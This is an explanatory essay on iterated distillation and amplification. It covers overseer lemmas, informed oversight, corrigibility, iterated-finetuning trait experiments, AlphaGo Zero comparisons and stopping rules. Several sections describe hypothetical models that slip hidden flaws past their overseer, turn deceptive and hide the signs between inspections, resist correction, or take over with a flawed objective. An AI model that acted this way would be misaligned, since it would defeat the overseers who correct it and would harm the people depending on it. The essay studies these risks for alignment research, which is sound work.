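The lemmas use Christiano's phrase "aligned at capacity c", which describes an agent that tries to do what we want on every input and does so with competence c. A weak model that proposes a useless bus timetable while trying to help is aligned at a low capacity. A model that behaves well only because it lacks the means to do harm is not aligned at any capacity.

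The oversight lemma covers only models that are less capable than their overseer, which is why ALBA needs throttling. Suppose a single number could measure capability, with X_n at 10 and its overseer, Amp_n, at 15. Engineers might aim for an X_(n+1) at 13, which improves on X_n but stays below the overseer. If the learning algorithm would reach 40 unrestricted, they have to hold it back, for example by using a smaller network or stopping training early. Copies of the new model might then raise the overseer to 19, which allows the next model to be more capable too.

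A model could also be less capable than its overseer at most tasks but more capable at one. Being better at persuasion would be especially dangerous, because keeping the model in check depends on the overseer's judgment.

Small steps also have a drawback, because they require more rounds and each round could break alignment. If a model has a 99.9% chance of staying aligned in each round, independently of the other rounds, its chance of staying aligned is about 90% over 100 rounds and about 37% over 1,000. Halving the size of each step roughly doubles the number of rounds, so it lowers the overall risk only if the risk per round falls by more than half.

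Errors in ordinary answers can also multiply. Suppose Amp_n answers correctly only if two subanswers are both correct, and each is correct 99% of the time. Its accuracy is then about 98%. If X_(n+1) matches this exactly and nobody corrects the errors, accuracy falls to 96%, 92% and 85% over the next three rounds, and after ten rounds almost no answer is right. Christiano acknowledged that the probability of failure could grow exponentially in this way. The bootstrapping lemma would then also have to show that amplification makes the system more reliable as well as more capable, perhaps by comparing the answers of several copies.

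### Flaws that only the model has noticed

The reasoning behind the oversight lemma goes roughly like this:

1. Amp_n is aligned, so it gives high ratings to actions that it believes are good for the user.
2. Training makes X_(n+1) choose actions that it expects Amp_n to rate highly.
3. Amp_n is more capable than X_(n+1), so it can see through any trick that X_(n+1) could devise.
4. The best way for X_(n+1) to earn high ratings is therefore to do what the user wants.

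Christiano saw that step 3 might fail. An overseer can be more capable in general and still miss something that the model has detected about its own action. For example, X_(n+1) might copy a page of a transit design report from an obscure thesis. It has the source in memory, but Amp_n might have to search every thesis ever written to find it. Or X_(n+1) might compare a thousand timetables and choose one with a flaw that it found during the search, while Amp_n sees only the finished timetable. Training then favours outputs with such hidden flaws, as it favours outputs that exploit any other weakness in the overseer's judgment.

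One of Christiano's proposed repairs is to make the overseer much smarter than the model, so that the overseer can work out for itself whatever the model has detected. This requires many more model calls per judgment. It also requires limiting the model's capability to a level further below the overseer's, which leaves less room for progress in each round.

His other fix, which he called "informed oversight", is to let the overseer inspect the model's internals. The model could share some of its network with a second system that explains its actions, so the explanations would draw on the same internal information as the actions. But this second system needs training too, and the overseer has to be able to tell an accurate explanation from one that only sounds right.

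Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a thought experiment to show why good results are not enough. Suppose an AI system writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it works. Confirming that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals, is much harder. Ratings based on solved cubes would be just as high if the program had this hidden function. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, and his main answer was informed oversight.

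### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Even perfect ratings cover only the situations that come up in training. A model might give excellent advice on ordinary transit plans but behave quite differently when a flood has closed half the network. Christiano considered this the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He could accept a model that became incompetent on unfamiliar inputs, as long as it did not start working against the user. IDA is bound to produce such inputs, because each round brings harder questions and H asks new kinds of subquestions as the assistants improve.

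He saw three promising kinds of remedy:

- Adversarial training: people or AI systems search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and engineers train it on those inputs.
- Verification: engineers prove that the model cannot behave badly on any input within some range.
- Transparency: engineers learn enough about the model's internal workings to see why it would or would not behave badly.

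Adversarial training is limited because nobody can give a model real control of a city's power grid to see what it would do, and a capable model may recognise a simulation.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger compared two ways to build such checks into the loop. One is intermittent oversight. Each time engineers update the assistant model, Amp_n uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to check the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. If it finds any, engineers can fix the problem or start again. But the model trains between checks, and if it becomes deceptive in that time, it may have begun to hide the signs before the next check.

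The alternative is relaxed adversarial training, in which Amp_n estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training lowers this estimate. That could steer the model away from deception before it appears. The risk is that training lowers the estimate without lowering the danger, leaving engineers with a model that passes every check but whose internals are harder to read.

Hubinger suggested that the overseer might check for myopia, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to the one Amp_n would give, and ignores the consequences. It therefore has no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. Checking for myopia may be easier than detecting deception directly.

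These checks still depend on the overseer being strong enough. Amp_n is at least as capable as the systems the model learned to imitate, but the model could overtake them if it finds a more efficient way of doing what they do. Hiding a fault may also be easier than finding one, in which case even a stronger overseer could miss it. Hubinger expected more trouble when the model trains on ratings than when it imitates, because ratings directly reward fooling H. But a model trained on ratings might also give H more useful information and so make H a better inspector. Hubinger compared the two methods by argument and did not test either.

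### Can all the parts work at once?

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the scheme, to which Christiano replied point by point. His overall complaint was that he could not find any one setting of the variables at which everything worked. Whenever Christiano answered one objection, the answer seemed to make another problem worse. Several of the choices have this structure:

| Choice | Trouble at one end | Trouble at the other end |
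|---|---|---|
| How exactly the model imitates people | Exact imitation takes a very powerful AI system, which nobody yet knows how to align | Inexact imitation leaves room for hidden flaws |
| How long each worker thinks | With a month per worker, there are too few examples to train on | With a day per worker, nobody may understand the whole problem |
| How many models check one another | A million models cost a million times as much | With only a few, all of them may be untrustworthy |

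Yudkowsky saw great promise in exact imitation because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person and would have no hidden traits that the person lacked. But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. So by the time engineers could build an exact imitation, they would already have a dangerously capable system.

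Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said his scheme relied instead on informed oversight and on reliable behaviour with unfamiliar inputs. He wrote that if somebody showed that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also conceded that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question and that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal. By then he had become pessimistic about having large numbers of models check one another, one of the ideas Yudkowsky had criticised.

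Yudkowsky also attacked the bootstrapping lemma, arguing that if kind people each carry out a few steps of a program none of them understands, their kindness doesn't affect what the program does. He asked how workers who begin the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening, could together invent a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. In his view, either someone understands the method or the workers are running a process whose purpose they can't judge. He rejected AlphaGo as a reassuring precedent because the rules of Go provide an outside standard of success.

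Christiano accepted that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment arises from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever wins people's approval. He wanted to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that if the combined system turned into a search for approval, the scheme would face the original problem again. Another critic later objected that pressure towards misalignment obviously exists, and Christiano answered that he aimed to remove it and had never claimed to have done so.

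The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether people can divide up difficult thinking while keeping its purpose in view. Christiano proposed settling this with experiments on simple tasks. He also argued that rival approaches to alignment face most of the same difficulties, which may be a good reason to continue the research but doesn't make either lemma more likely to be true.

### Does alignment mean anything apart from capability?

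Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, thought the induction was flawed because it made no sense to call an agent "aligned" without saying how capable it was. Suppose H trains X_1 with a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. In the best case, every later overseer passes this reward on unchanged. Eventually some model, X_n, becomes powerful enough to take over. Its overseer, Amp_(n−1), doesn't object, because it has the same objective. X_n then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where the reward no longer matches what is good for people. The result is a disaster, even though the models' goals stayed the same and only their power changed.

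A commenter on a later post by Armstrong gave a simple example of how this could happen, in which a model is indifferent to how much energy it uses and each successor uses ten times as much as the one before. If the first model uses one watt, nobody will have a reason to notice its indifference for several rounds. After ten increases, the figure is 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large power stations.

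Christiano replied that Armstrong's objection fails if "aligned" means "trying its best to do what we want". A model isn't doing its best for people if it gives its successor goals that they can plainly see would harm them. A model that is trying its best might still fail because it doesn't know how to pass on the right aims, but Christiano wanted to treat such failures one by one. Armstrong objected that finding out what people really want is the core of the problem. Christiano answered that a helper doesn't need to know this in advance, and that he could try his best to help an alien whose mind had nothing in common with his own.

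Christiano and Armstrong nearly agreed on where the danger lay. Christiano mentioned that a trained model may generalise catastrophically to new situations, and Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered it a general problem of machine learning that could arise even with a perfect reward, so he kept it separate from the argument about overseers. Separating the two makes the induction clearer but doesn't protect users from such a model.

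Armstrong returned to the subject after further discussion with Christiano. A model may be "nice" only because certain harmful options have never occurred to it, and this niceness may not carry over to a more capable successor. Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger. An aligned model acts well, judges more capable models in a way that keeps them aligned, and passes this way of judging on to them. Armstrong accepted that this property could pass from round to round, but found it much less intuitive that H could establish it in the first model. He suspected that any such property would be either too narrow to be safe or so complete that it already contained everything people value, making the induction unnecessary.

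One reader suggested a property between these extremes. A model could want to help people, recognize that it doesn't yet know how best to do so, and ask them or defer to them when in doubt. It could keep this property for many rounds before learning what people value.

### Corrigibility as the property to preserve

Christiano had already given a similar answer in *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017. Researchers often call an AI system "corrigible" if it lets people switch it off, but Christiano used the word for any system that helps its users find and correct mistakes in it, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their own preferences and stay in control of their resources. He wrote that in his earlier arguments he should have claimed that each round preserves corrigibility rather than benign behaviour.

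Christiano gave two reasons corrigibility might be easier to preserve. First, it doesn't require an accurate picture of human values. A model needs very little information about people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Second, he thought it was easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise a misleading plan, so a model capable of deceiving its overseer should also be able to predict that the overseer would object.

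The other reason is that a corrigible model may correct its own errors. A model with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would prefer a more accurate idea, so it will try to reduce the error when it helps to build the next model. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning a range of starting points that all lead to roughly the same acceptable outcome, which would give AI designers more room for error.

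A simple formula shows what this would change. Let e_n be the error in the model's aims after round n. Each round adds a new error, d, and correction removes a share, k, of the existing one:

e_(n+1) = (1 − k) × e_n + d.

With d = 1 and no correction (k = 0), the error reaches 50 after 50 rounds. If each round removes a fifth of the error, it levels off at d/k = 1/0.2 = 5. Suppose a model stops accepting correction once its error exceeds 10. With d = 1, the loop stays safe indefinitely. With d = 3, the error heads towards 15, so it eventually passes 10, after which correction stops and the error keeps growing. A basin therefore protects against disturbances in each round that are small relative to its width.

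A model must also accept correction for the right reason. If it accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals, a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's can turn the two into adversaries. Christiano hoped to avoid this with models that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct the model.

He did not claim that corrigibility solves everything. Some small changes to a model could still move it out of the basin. A model that learns to be corrigible may also not be corrigible on unfamiliar inputs, so the checks that Hubinger described are still needed. Yudkowsky doubted that corrigibility has a simple core that training could find by selecting for thinking that seems corrigible over short ranges of capability. Christiano put the chance of finding a clean definition in advance at about 50%, though he didn't think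 the scheme needed one. Researchers have since proposed a formal definition that extends to any new agents a corrigible agent creates, but they have tested it only in two small simulated worlds.

*The limits of corrigibility* argues that, except in a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and more so as the AI system's decisions become more powerful and long-term. In the transit example, a model has to choose which facts to show H first. If the order could change H's mind, the model can't just defer to H's preferences, because its choice helps form them. In the discussion of *Current thoughts*, Christiano argued that an aligned AI system only needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect however they choose. One participant replied that a system that can't work out what people would conclude on reflection is incompetent in an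 important respect, and probably in others.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering. Engineers test a system, understand its problems and design fixes, and they need the system to be corrigible so that it doesn't interfere. Training can reward corrigible behaviour but cannot measure the motive behind it. If training gives the model a slightly wrong motive, the model may then correct its mistakes by the wrong standard.

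Some people like the idea of an AI system that does only what its supervisors would approve of, but doubt IDA, which was supposed to be a way of building one. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) discusses that idea separately from IDA.

### What happens to traits in repeated training

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is "trying to do what the user wants", but researchers can give a model a noticeable trait and measure how the trait changes when later models train on its outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven traits, including flattery of the user, contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck. An "idempotent" operation has no further effect when repeated. For each trait, the researchers trained a first model on a small set of examples, then trained each later model on data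 generated by the one before it. Another AI model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

Researchers compared ordinary imitation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. In the DPO runs, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as though users always preferred the latest model's answers.

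| Training method | Starting point of each cycle | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Imitating longer documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous model | Grew under a wide range of settings |
| DPO | Original model | Mostly did not grow |

Imitation rarely made a trait grow, and small changes to the setup could prevent the growth. One model's belief in luck increased when the researchers began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. They repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random numbers after the first stage, and the increase never recurred. With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles without growing. When imitation did strengthen a trait, the models usually became less coherent, and one "lucky" model's answers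 ended up as little more than rows of emojis. DPO was more worrying because the models often remained coherent as the trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter.

This is some evidence that not every small bias would grow over successive rounds of IDA. It is also a reason not to save computation by starting each model from the previous one's state, since traits grew reliably in the DPO experiments that did this. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of preference-training cycles that build directly on one another.

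The results are less reassuring if the trait is alignment itself. A good trait that fades a little with each copy would be lost over many rounds, just as a bad one would. In the imitation experiments, every cycle started again from the original model, so that model's own habits replaced any traits that were not copied. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the original model was trustworthy. A harmful trait that merely persists is also a failure of the loop, since the overseer was supposed to remove it.

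The experiments also had no amplified overseer. No person or group of models split up questions, looked for faults or decided which answers to keep, so the experiments tested neither lemma. The researchers used fairly small datasets and measured each trait with only 12 questions. A closer test would plant a harmful trait in X_n, have H work with copies of X_n, and measure how much of the trait reaches X_(n+1).

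H might struggle in such a test even if it read every training example. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cloud and co-authors in which one model passed beliefs to another through data that contained no mention of them. If the same can happen in IDA, an overseer could correctly approve each answer, and the next model could still learn something nobody intended from the set as a whole.

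## How far can capability rise from round to round?

An aligned model would be of little use if the loop stopped improving it after a few rounds. The clearest case of a similar loop that kept improving its model is the training of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Christiano used as a comparison in 2017. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and became far stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

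### How AlphaGo Zero improves

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network can pick a move at once, but the program chooses better moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of possible moves. It favours moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
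2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The program adds this evaluation to the average for every move on the line, then starts again.
4. After 1,600 repetitions, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program compares how often it tried each move and chooses accordingly.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, but the lines that start with A keep turning out badly. The search might try A 240 times and B 1,200 times, so B's share rises to 75%. The network is then trained to give B about 75% straight away, and to predict the winner of the game more accurately. The next search starts from this better network and spends less time on A.

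In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, the same network was rated only 3,055, a gap that implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

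In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy improvement operator turns a policy into a better one. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, AlphaGo Zero uses such an operator and converges towards its fixed point, a model that amplification no longer improves. Perfect play would be a fixed point, because no search can improve on it. The trained network was still far from any fixed point, since search raised its rating by 2,130 points. A loop can therefore stall even when amplification still works well, if the network is too small to learn what the search finds.

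### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed nearly the same method for the board game Hex and named it expert iteration. It trains a policy to imitate the result of a search guided by that same policy, then repeats. They call the fast policy network the apprentice, which corresponds to X_n, and the search the expert, which corresponds to Amp_n.

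According to "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search", how fast the apprentice learns depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. If the apprentice X_n has a rating of 1,000 and the expert Amp_n has a rating of 1,400, the next apprentice can gain up to 400 points. If it reaches only 1,250, distillation has lost 150 of those points. A model can exceed this limit, as students did when they outperformed their weak supervisors in experiments by Burns and colleagues, but the limit is a reasonable guide when the model learns mostly by imitation.

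In Hex, distillation lost very little at first. A network trained on moves from a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the researchers used this network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the length of the plain search won only 56%. Training a network on one round of search therefore improved the next round much more than extra search time did. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with equal numbers of search steps, and its training curves had not levelled off.

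The form of the training data also mattered. The researchers trained one network to predict the move the search chose, and another to predict how the search divided its attempts among the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because it had learned which mistakes do little harm. When IDA uses a single final answer as the label, the model gets no information about which other answers H nearly gave and which H would never have accepted.

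### What a score adds

In Go and Hex, the rules decide who won. Christiano and colleagues identify the lack of such an external objective as the main difference between their method and expert iteration, since in IDA the goal exists only in how H combines the answers:

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | A network that picks a move at once | X_n, which answers in one call |
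| Amplification | 1,600 steps of tree search | H working with copies of X_n |
| Distillation | Training on the search's choices and the winner | Training on Amp_n's answers or ratings |
| Outside standard | The result of the game | None |

The score also lets engineers reject a bad round. Before a new version of the AlphaGo Zero network could supply training games, it had to play 400 games against the current best version and win more than 55% of them. If the two were equally strong, the new version would pass only about 2% of the time. In IDA, H could compare the answers of X_n and X_(n+1), but this test would depend on the same judgment that produced the training data. Anthony and colleagues found that they didn't need such a test for Hex, although their training still used search results and finished games, which depend on the game's rules.

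In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader observed that somebody eventually wins each game, which stops the network from "departing reality entirely". In another comment, a reader asked whether IDA has a similar anchor, because H answers without help at the bottom of the tree. Those answers do anchor the training data, but the result of a simulated game gives the network information it did not have, even if both players move at random. When H asks a copy of X_n a subquestion, the reply contains only what X_n has already learned. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero has a firmer anchor than IDA usually does and is less likely to become unstable, which was partly why he ran the 2018 experiments.

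For real-world tasks, he hoped to replace tree search with an operation like "think longer", which might make a policy both more capable and better aligned. Search that pursues a simple goal in the world would not keep a system aligned.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this replacement removed what made AlphaGo work. In his 2018 critique, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes tree search as an algorithm that people understand. Running it longer gives better moves, and a network can learn shortcuts that let a short search achieve some of what a much longer one would. The formal score at the end of the game keeps the system aimed at winning. In his view, nothing comparable shows that repeated rounds of human judgment will keep producing better results.

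Yudkowsky's counterexample is a network that plays Go by running repeatedly on its own internal state, and whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers could train a second network to output the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run the first network from there, and then train the second to output later states. This looks like amplification and distillation, but the original network may stop improving, however long it runs. Without an outside score, it has only "whatever opinion it converges to" as a measure of its play. He concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very capable by itself, given unlimited time.

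Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos with a good deal. But as he understood the scheme, its workers live for a day and may be less intelligent than the average person, and he wasn't sure that any number of them would ever invent the wheel. Christiano's reply therefore depends on a claim about people that neither of them had tested.

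Tree search is also less certain to improve a policy than this contrast suggests. In the definition used by Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, a policy improvement operator must satisfy

V_new(s) ≥ V_old(s) for every situation s,

where V(s) is the average result the policy achieves from s. The new policy must also do strictly better in at least one situation, unless the old one was already optimal. Choosing actions with higher estimated values guarantees this if the estimates are exact. If they are wrong, the policy can get worse. For example, if move A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%, but the search overestimates B at 65%, switching to B costs 10 percentage points.

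AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, can have this problem too. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), AlphaZero's search improves the policy only while its value estimates are accurate enough. Improvement is also not guaranteed when the search is short, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, does guarantee improvement with a short search, but *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) notes that the proof also assumes correct values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a proof unusual for methods of this kind, which people often use mainly as rules of thumb.

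Yudkowsky was right that researchers can analyse tree search precisely. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), for instance, showed that AlphaZero's search approximates the solution to a well-defined optimisation problem. No comparable analysis exists for a person consulting assistants. But the lack of an outside score is the more serious part of his objection, because in Go a steady supply of finished games helps correct the value estimates that the search depends on.

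Even a true score corrects only the mistakes that come up in training. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that also learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to defeat it. The opponent won by leading KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, in positions a human can easily handle. KataGo lost all 1,048 games without search and 973 out of 1,000 with 4,096 steps of search per move. Amplification by search barely helped because the search relied on a network that misjudged these positions. KataGo's developer then trained it on such positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new circular attacks that worked, including one that won 65% of games against a version using 4,096 steps of search per move.

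### Reachable models and obstructions

In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to describe how far amplification can go. He considered only policies that can run fast enough to use, such as those that fit in a network of a certain size. One policy counts as at least as good as another, written A ⪰ B, if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. Let Amp(A) be H working with copies of A, so that Amp_n is Amp(X_n). A policy C is reachable from A if there is a chain of fast policies

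A = B_0, B_1, …, B_m = C

in which each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before, or Amp(B_i) ⪰ B_(i+1).

For example, a loop could learn to add up lists of expenses even if H can only add two numbers. If a model can handle lists of up to k entries, H can split a list of 2k entries in half, ask two copies of the model for the totals and add them. H alone can handle two entries, so there is a chain of models that handle 2, 4, 8 and 16. Some steps can be smaller, as in the chain 2, 3, 6, 11, 16, which matters because distillation usually loses some capability.

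Now suppose some of the expenses are in a foreign currency, and neither H nor the starting model knows the exchange rate or can look it up. H can't get the rate by consulting more copies of the model. Christiano called this kind of boundary an obstruction. It divides the possible policies into two groups, and amplifying a policy in the lower group never makes it at least as good as any policy in the upper one. Here the upper group contains the models that know the rate. Further rounds don't help, but giving H a table of exchange rates does, so where the boundary lies depends on the tools and procedure that amplification uses.

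Whenever some policy is unreachable, there must be an obstruction. It is the boundary between a lower group, containing every reachable policy, and an upper group, containing all the others. Amplifying a policy in the lower group cannot match one in the upper group, because the upper one would then be reachable. Researchers can therefore look both for better ways to amplify and for boundaries that current ways cannot cross.

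Christiano was less interested in missing facts, which are a simple obstruction, than in ideas slightly too complicated for any one worker to understand. In his example, workers who have never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each has only a day to work. There may be nothing a worker could read in one day that would make the theory clear. The understanding would have to be spread over many workers, and they would have to get every sentence right even though none of them understood the theory. Christiano called this a hard problem. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's doubt that such workers could invent a training method that requires calculus.

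He also described the ceiling as a fixed point. If distillation were perfect, X_1 would answer as H does, Amp_1 would be equivalent to H consulting copies of H, and each further round would add another layer to the tree. Under some simplifying assumptions, the sequence converges to a policy he called Ω, which is close to an endless tree of people who can all delegate questions to others. No computer could run Ω, but it depends only on H and the amplification procedure, so the loop cannot produce a system that does anything Ω cannot do, whatever network the engineers use.

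### An argument for reaching the top

In 2017 Christiano argued that the loop would eventually reach the best performance its learning algorithm allows, provided that three conditions hold:

- Crossing: for every level of capability except the highest possible one, there is some agent below that level that amplification would raise above it.
- Monotonicity: if agent A is at least as capable as agent B, then Amp(A) is at least as capable as Amp(B).
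- Attainment: distillation produces a model at least as capable as the infimum of the overseer and the learning algorithm, meaning that it can do whatever both of them can reach.

Improvement in every round is not enough to meet the crossing condition. A model whose capability rises from 0 to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on improves forever but never reaches 20. Similarly, *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) proves that in ordinary reinforcement learning, repeatedly applying an operator that improves a policy's choices may never lead to the best policy.

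For simplicity, this argument treats capability as a single number. Suppose the learning algorithm could reach 100, but the models in the loop get arbitrarily close to 80 and never exceed it. Then 80 is their supremum, the lowest level that none of them exceeds.

1. By crossing, there is some agent below 80 that amplification would raise above it. Say it starts at 76 and rises to 83.
2. Some model X_n must be at 76 or above, because otherwise 76 would be a lower ceiling than 80.
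3. By monotonicity, Amp_n is at 83 or above.
4. By attainment, X_(n+1) is at least at the lower of 83 and 100, which is 83.

This contradicts the assumption that no model exceeds 80. The same reasoning rules out every ceiling below 100. If levels above 100 are possible in principle, crossing also applies at 100, so after a finite number of rounds the amplified overseer passes 100 and the next model reaches that level.

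However, Christiano treated levels of capability as a complete lattice rather than as a single number. In a complete lattice, two levels may be incomparable, but any set of them has a supremum and an infimum. If the overseer scores 15 in planning and 8 in arithmetic, and the learning algorithm can reach 12 in planning and 20 in arithmetic, their infimum is 12 in planning and 8 in arithmetic. The attainment condition still makes sense, but the second step of the argument can fail.

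Suppose the models' scores in planning and arithmetic both go from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and so on, always covering half of the remaining distance to 10, so their supremum is 10 in both skills. An agent that scores 10 in planning and 5 in arithmetic is below this supremum, so it would satisfy the crossing condition there if amplification raised it above the supremum. But no model in the sequence scores 10 in planning, so none is at least as capable as this agent, and monotonicity gives no reason to expect Amp_n to exceed 10. The models could keep approaching 10 without reaching it, even if the algorithm allowed 100. A stronger crossing condition could require amplification to raise the loop's own models past every ceiling, but that would assume most of what the argument is supposed to prove.

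Monotonicity, the assumption that a better model always makes a better assistant, is also doubtful. It holds in the expenses example, where a model that handles longer lists is always more useful. With a human overseer, however, a more accurate model might write reports too long for H to read, and a less accurate model that gives short answers might then help more. One commenter on Christiano's definitions pointed out that amplifying a worse policy may sometimes give a better result than amplifying a better one. A chain can therefore include a step to a worse policy, but engineers have no obvious way to find one that would help.

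The ordering is hard to define. If ranking policy A above policy B requires A to be at least as good in every likely situation, very few pairs of policies can be ranked. KataGo beats people in almost all Go situations but misjudges circular groups that people handle easily, so neither ranks above the other. Another commenter suggested comparing policies by their average performance over the situations we expect. This makes policies easier to rank, but the average could hide a rare disaster. Defining the ordering is also circular, because deciding which policies are better requires a standard of good behaviour, and Christiano introduced amplification largely because nobody could write one down.

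Christiano acknowledged that he had not formalised the argument and that it rested on a "leaky abstraction" of capabilities. Even if the conditions hold, the argument guarantees only that the number of rounds is finite. If each round improved the model's score by 1%, doubling the score would take about 70 rounds, and each round would cost money.

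## When should the loop stop?

Every further round costs money and gives the model another chance to go wrong, so someone eventually has to decide that X_n is the last model. The texts that introduced IDA don't fully explain how to decide this. In ALBA, the 2016 version, the designer fixes the number of rounds, N, in advance. In 2017, Christiano argued only that a finite number of rounds is enough, without giving the number or a way to recognise the last round.

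In a 2020 summary, Nguyen described an ideal outcome in which one system amplifies and distils itself until it becomes the strongest AI possible, or at least the strongest people will ever attain. Christiano thought this was too strong and suggested running the loop until it produces the best AI that developers can train with their available data, computing power and "prosaic" methods, meaning methods that need no fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Nguyen also wrote that the process might take anywhere from seconds to millennia. Christiano answered that the rounds happen in parallel with ordinary training, so the loop takes exactly as long as the training does.

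On this view, developers stop IDA when they would have stopped training the model anyway. This keeps the model competitive, but developers usually end training because of performance and cost, neither of which shows whether the model is still aligned.

### Four kinds of rule

Developers could base the decision on any of four things:

| Stop when | What the rule measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
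| Amp_n no longer beats X_n | How much the next model could learn | The questions may be too easy, or the judge may miss the difference |
| The budget for computation or labels runs out | Cost | Cost says little about capability or alignment |
| X_n is good enough for a chosen job | Performance on tests of that job | The tests may cover only the parts that are easy to score |
| The overseer can no longer vouch for X_(n+1) | The overseer's confidence | The overseer may be confident and wrong |

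If Amp_n gives no better answers than X_n, another round of imitation will not improve the model. Engineers are unlikely to see an exact fixed point, though. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. They would have to stop when the gain from amplification is too small to matter, and small gains are hard to measure. Suppose a judge compares answers to 100 questions and prefers Amp_n's answer 52 times. Two equally good systems would often produce this result, since the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. With 2,500 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1 point, and a 52% preference starts to be evidence that Amp_n is better. But on the hardest questions the judge is H with copies of the model, so a weakness they share could make a bad answer look as good as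 a better one.

Amp_n can also keep beating X_n after progress has stalled, so engineers need to compare X_(n+1) with X_n as well.

A budget is easy to enforce, but it may stop a loop that is working well or allow one to continue after it has gone wrong. If developers pay for eight rounds and the model becomes misaligned in the third, they will train with a misaligned assistant for five more rounds if they follow the budget alone.

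The stopping rule closest to Christiano's safety argument is to stop when the overseer can't vouch for the next model. Hubinger's intermittent oversight, in which Amp_n carries out inspections, could provide the check. Engineers would keep X_n if its successor failed the inspection and they couldn't fix the fault. Hubinger warned that models might never pass, because training may not produce ones transparent enough to inspect. The loop would then end almost at once, with a model too weak to be useful.

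An overseer may also approve a model that it should reject. Armstrong's *ALBA: can you be aligned at increased capacity* describes a scenario in which the overseer shares the model's flawed objective. The overseer would sincerely approve every model up to the disaster, so a rule based on its approval would never stop the loop.

One response is to use a standard that the models can't change. *ReSI* (2026) describes a bounded loop for improving safety, in which each update has to pass a fixed "Pareto gate". A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. A fixed gate can't drift as the models change, but it also can't adapt to detect new kinds of failure.

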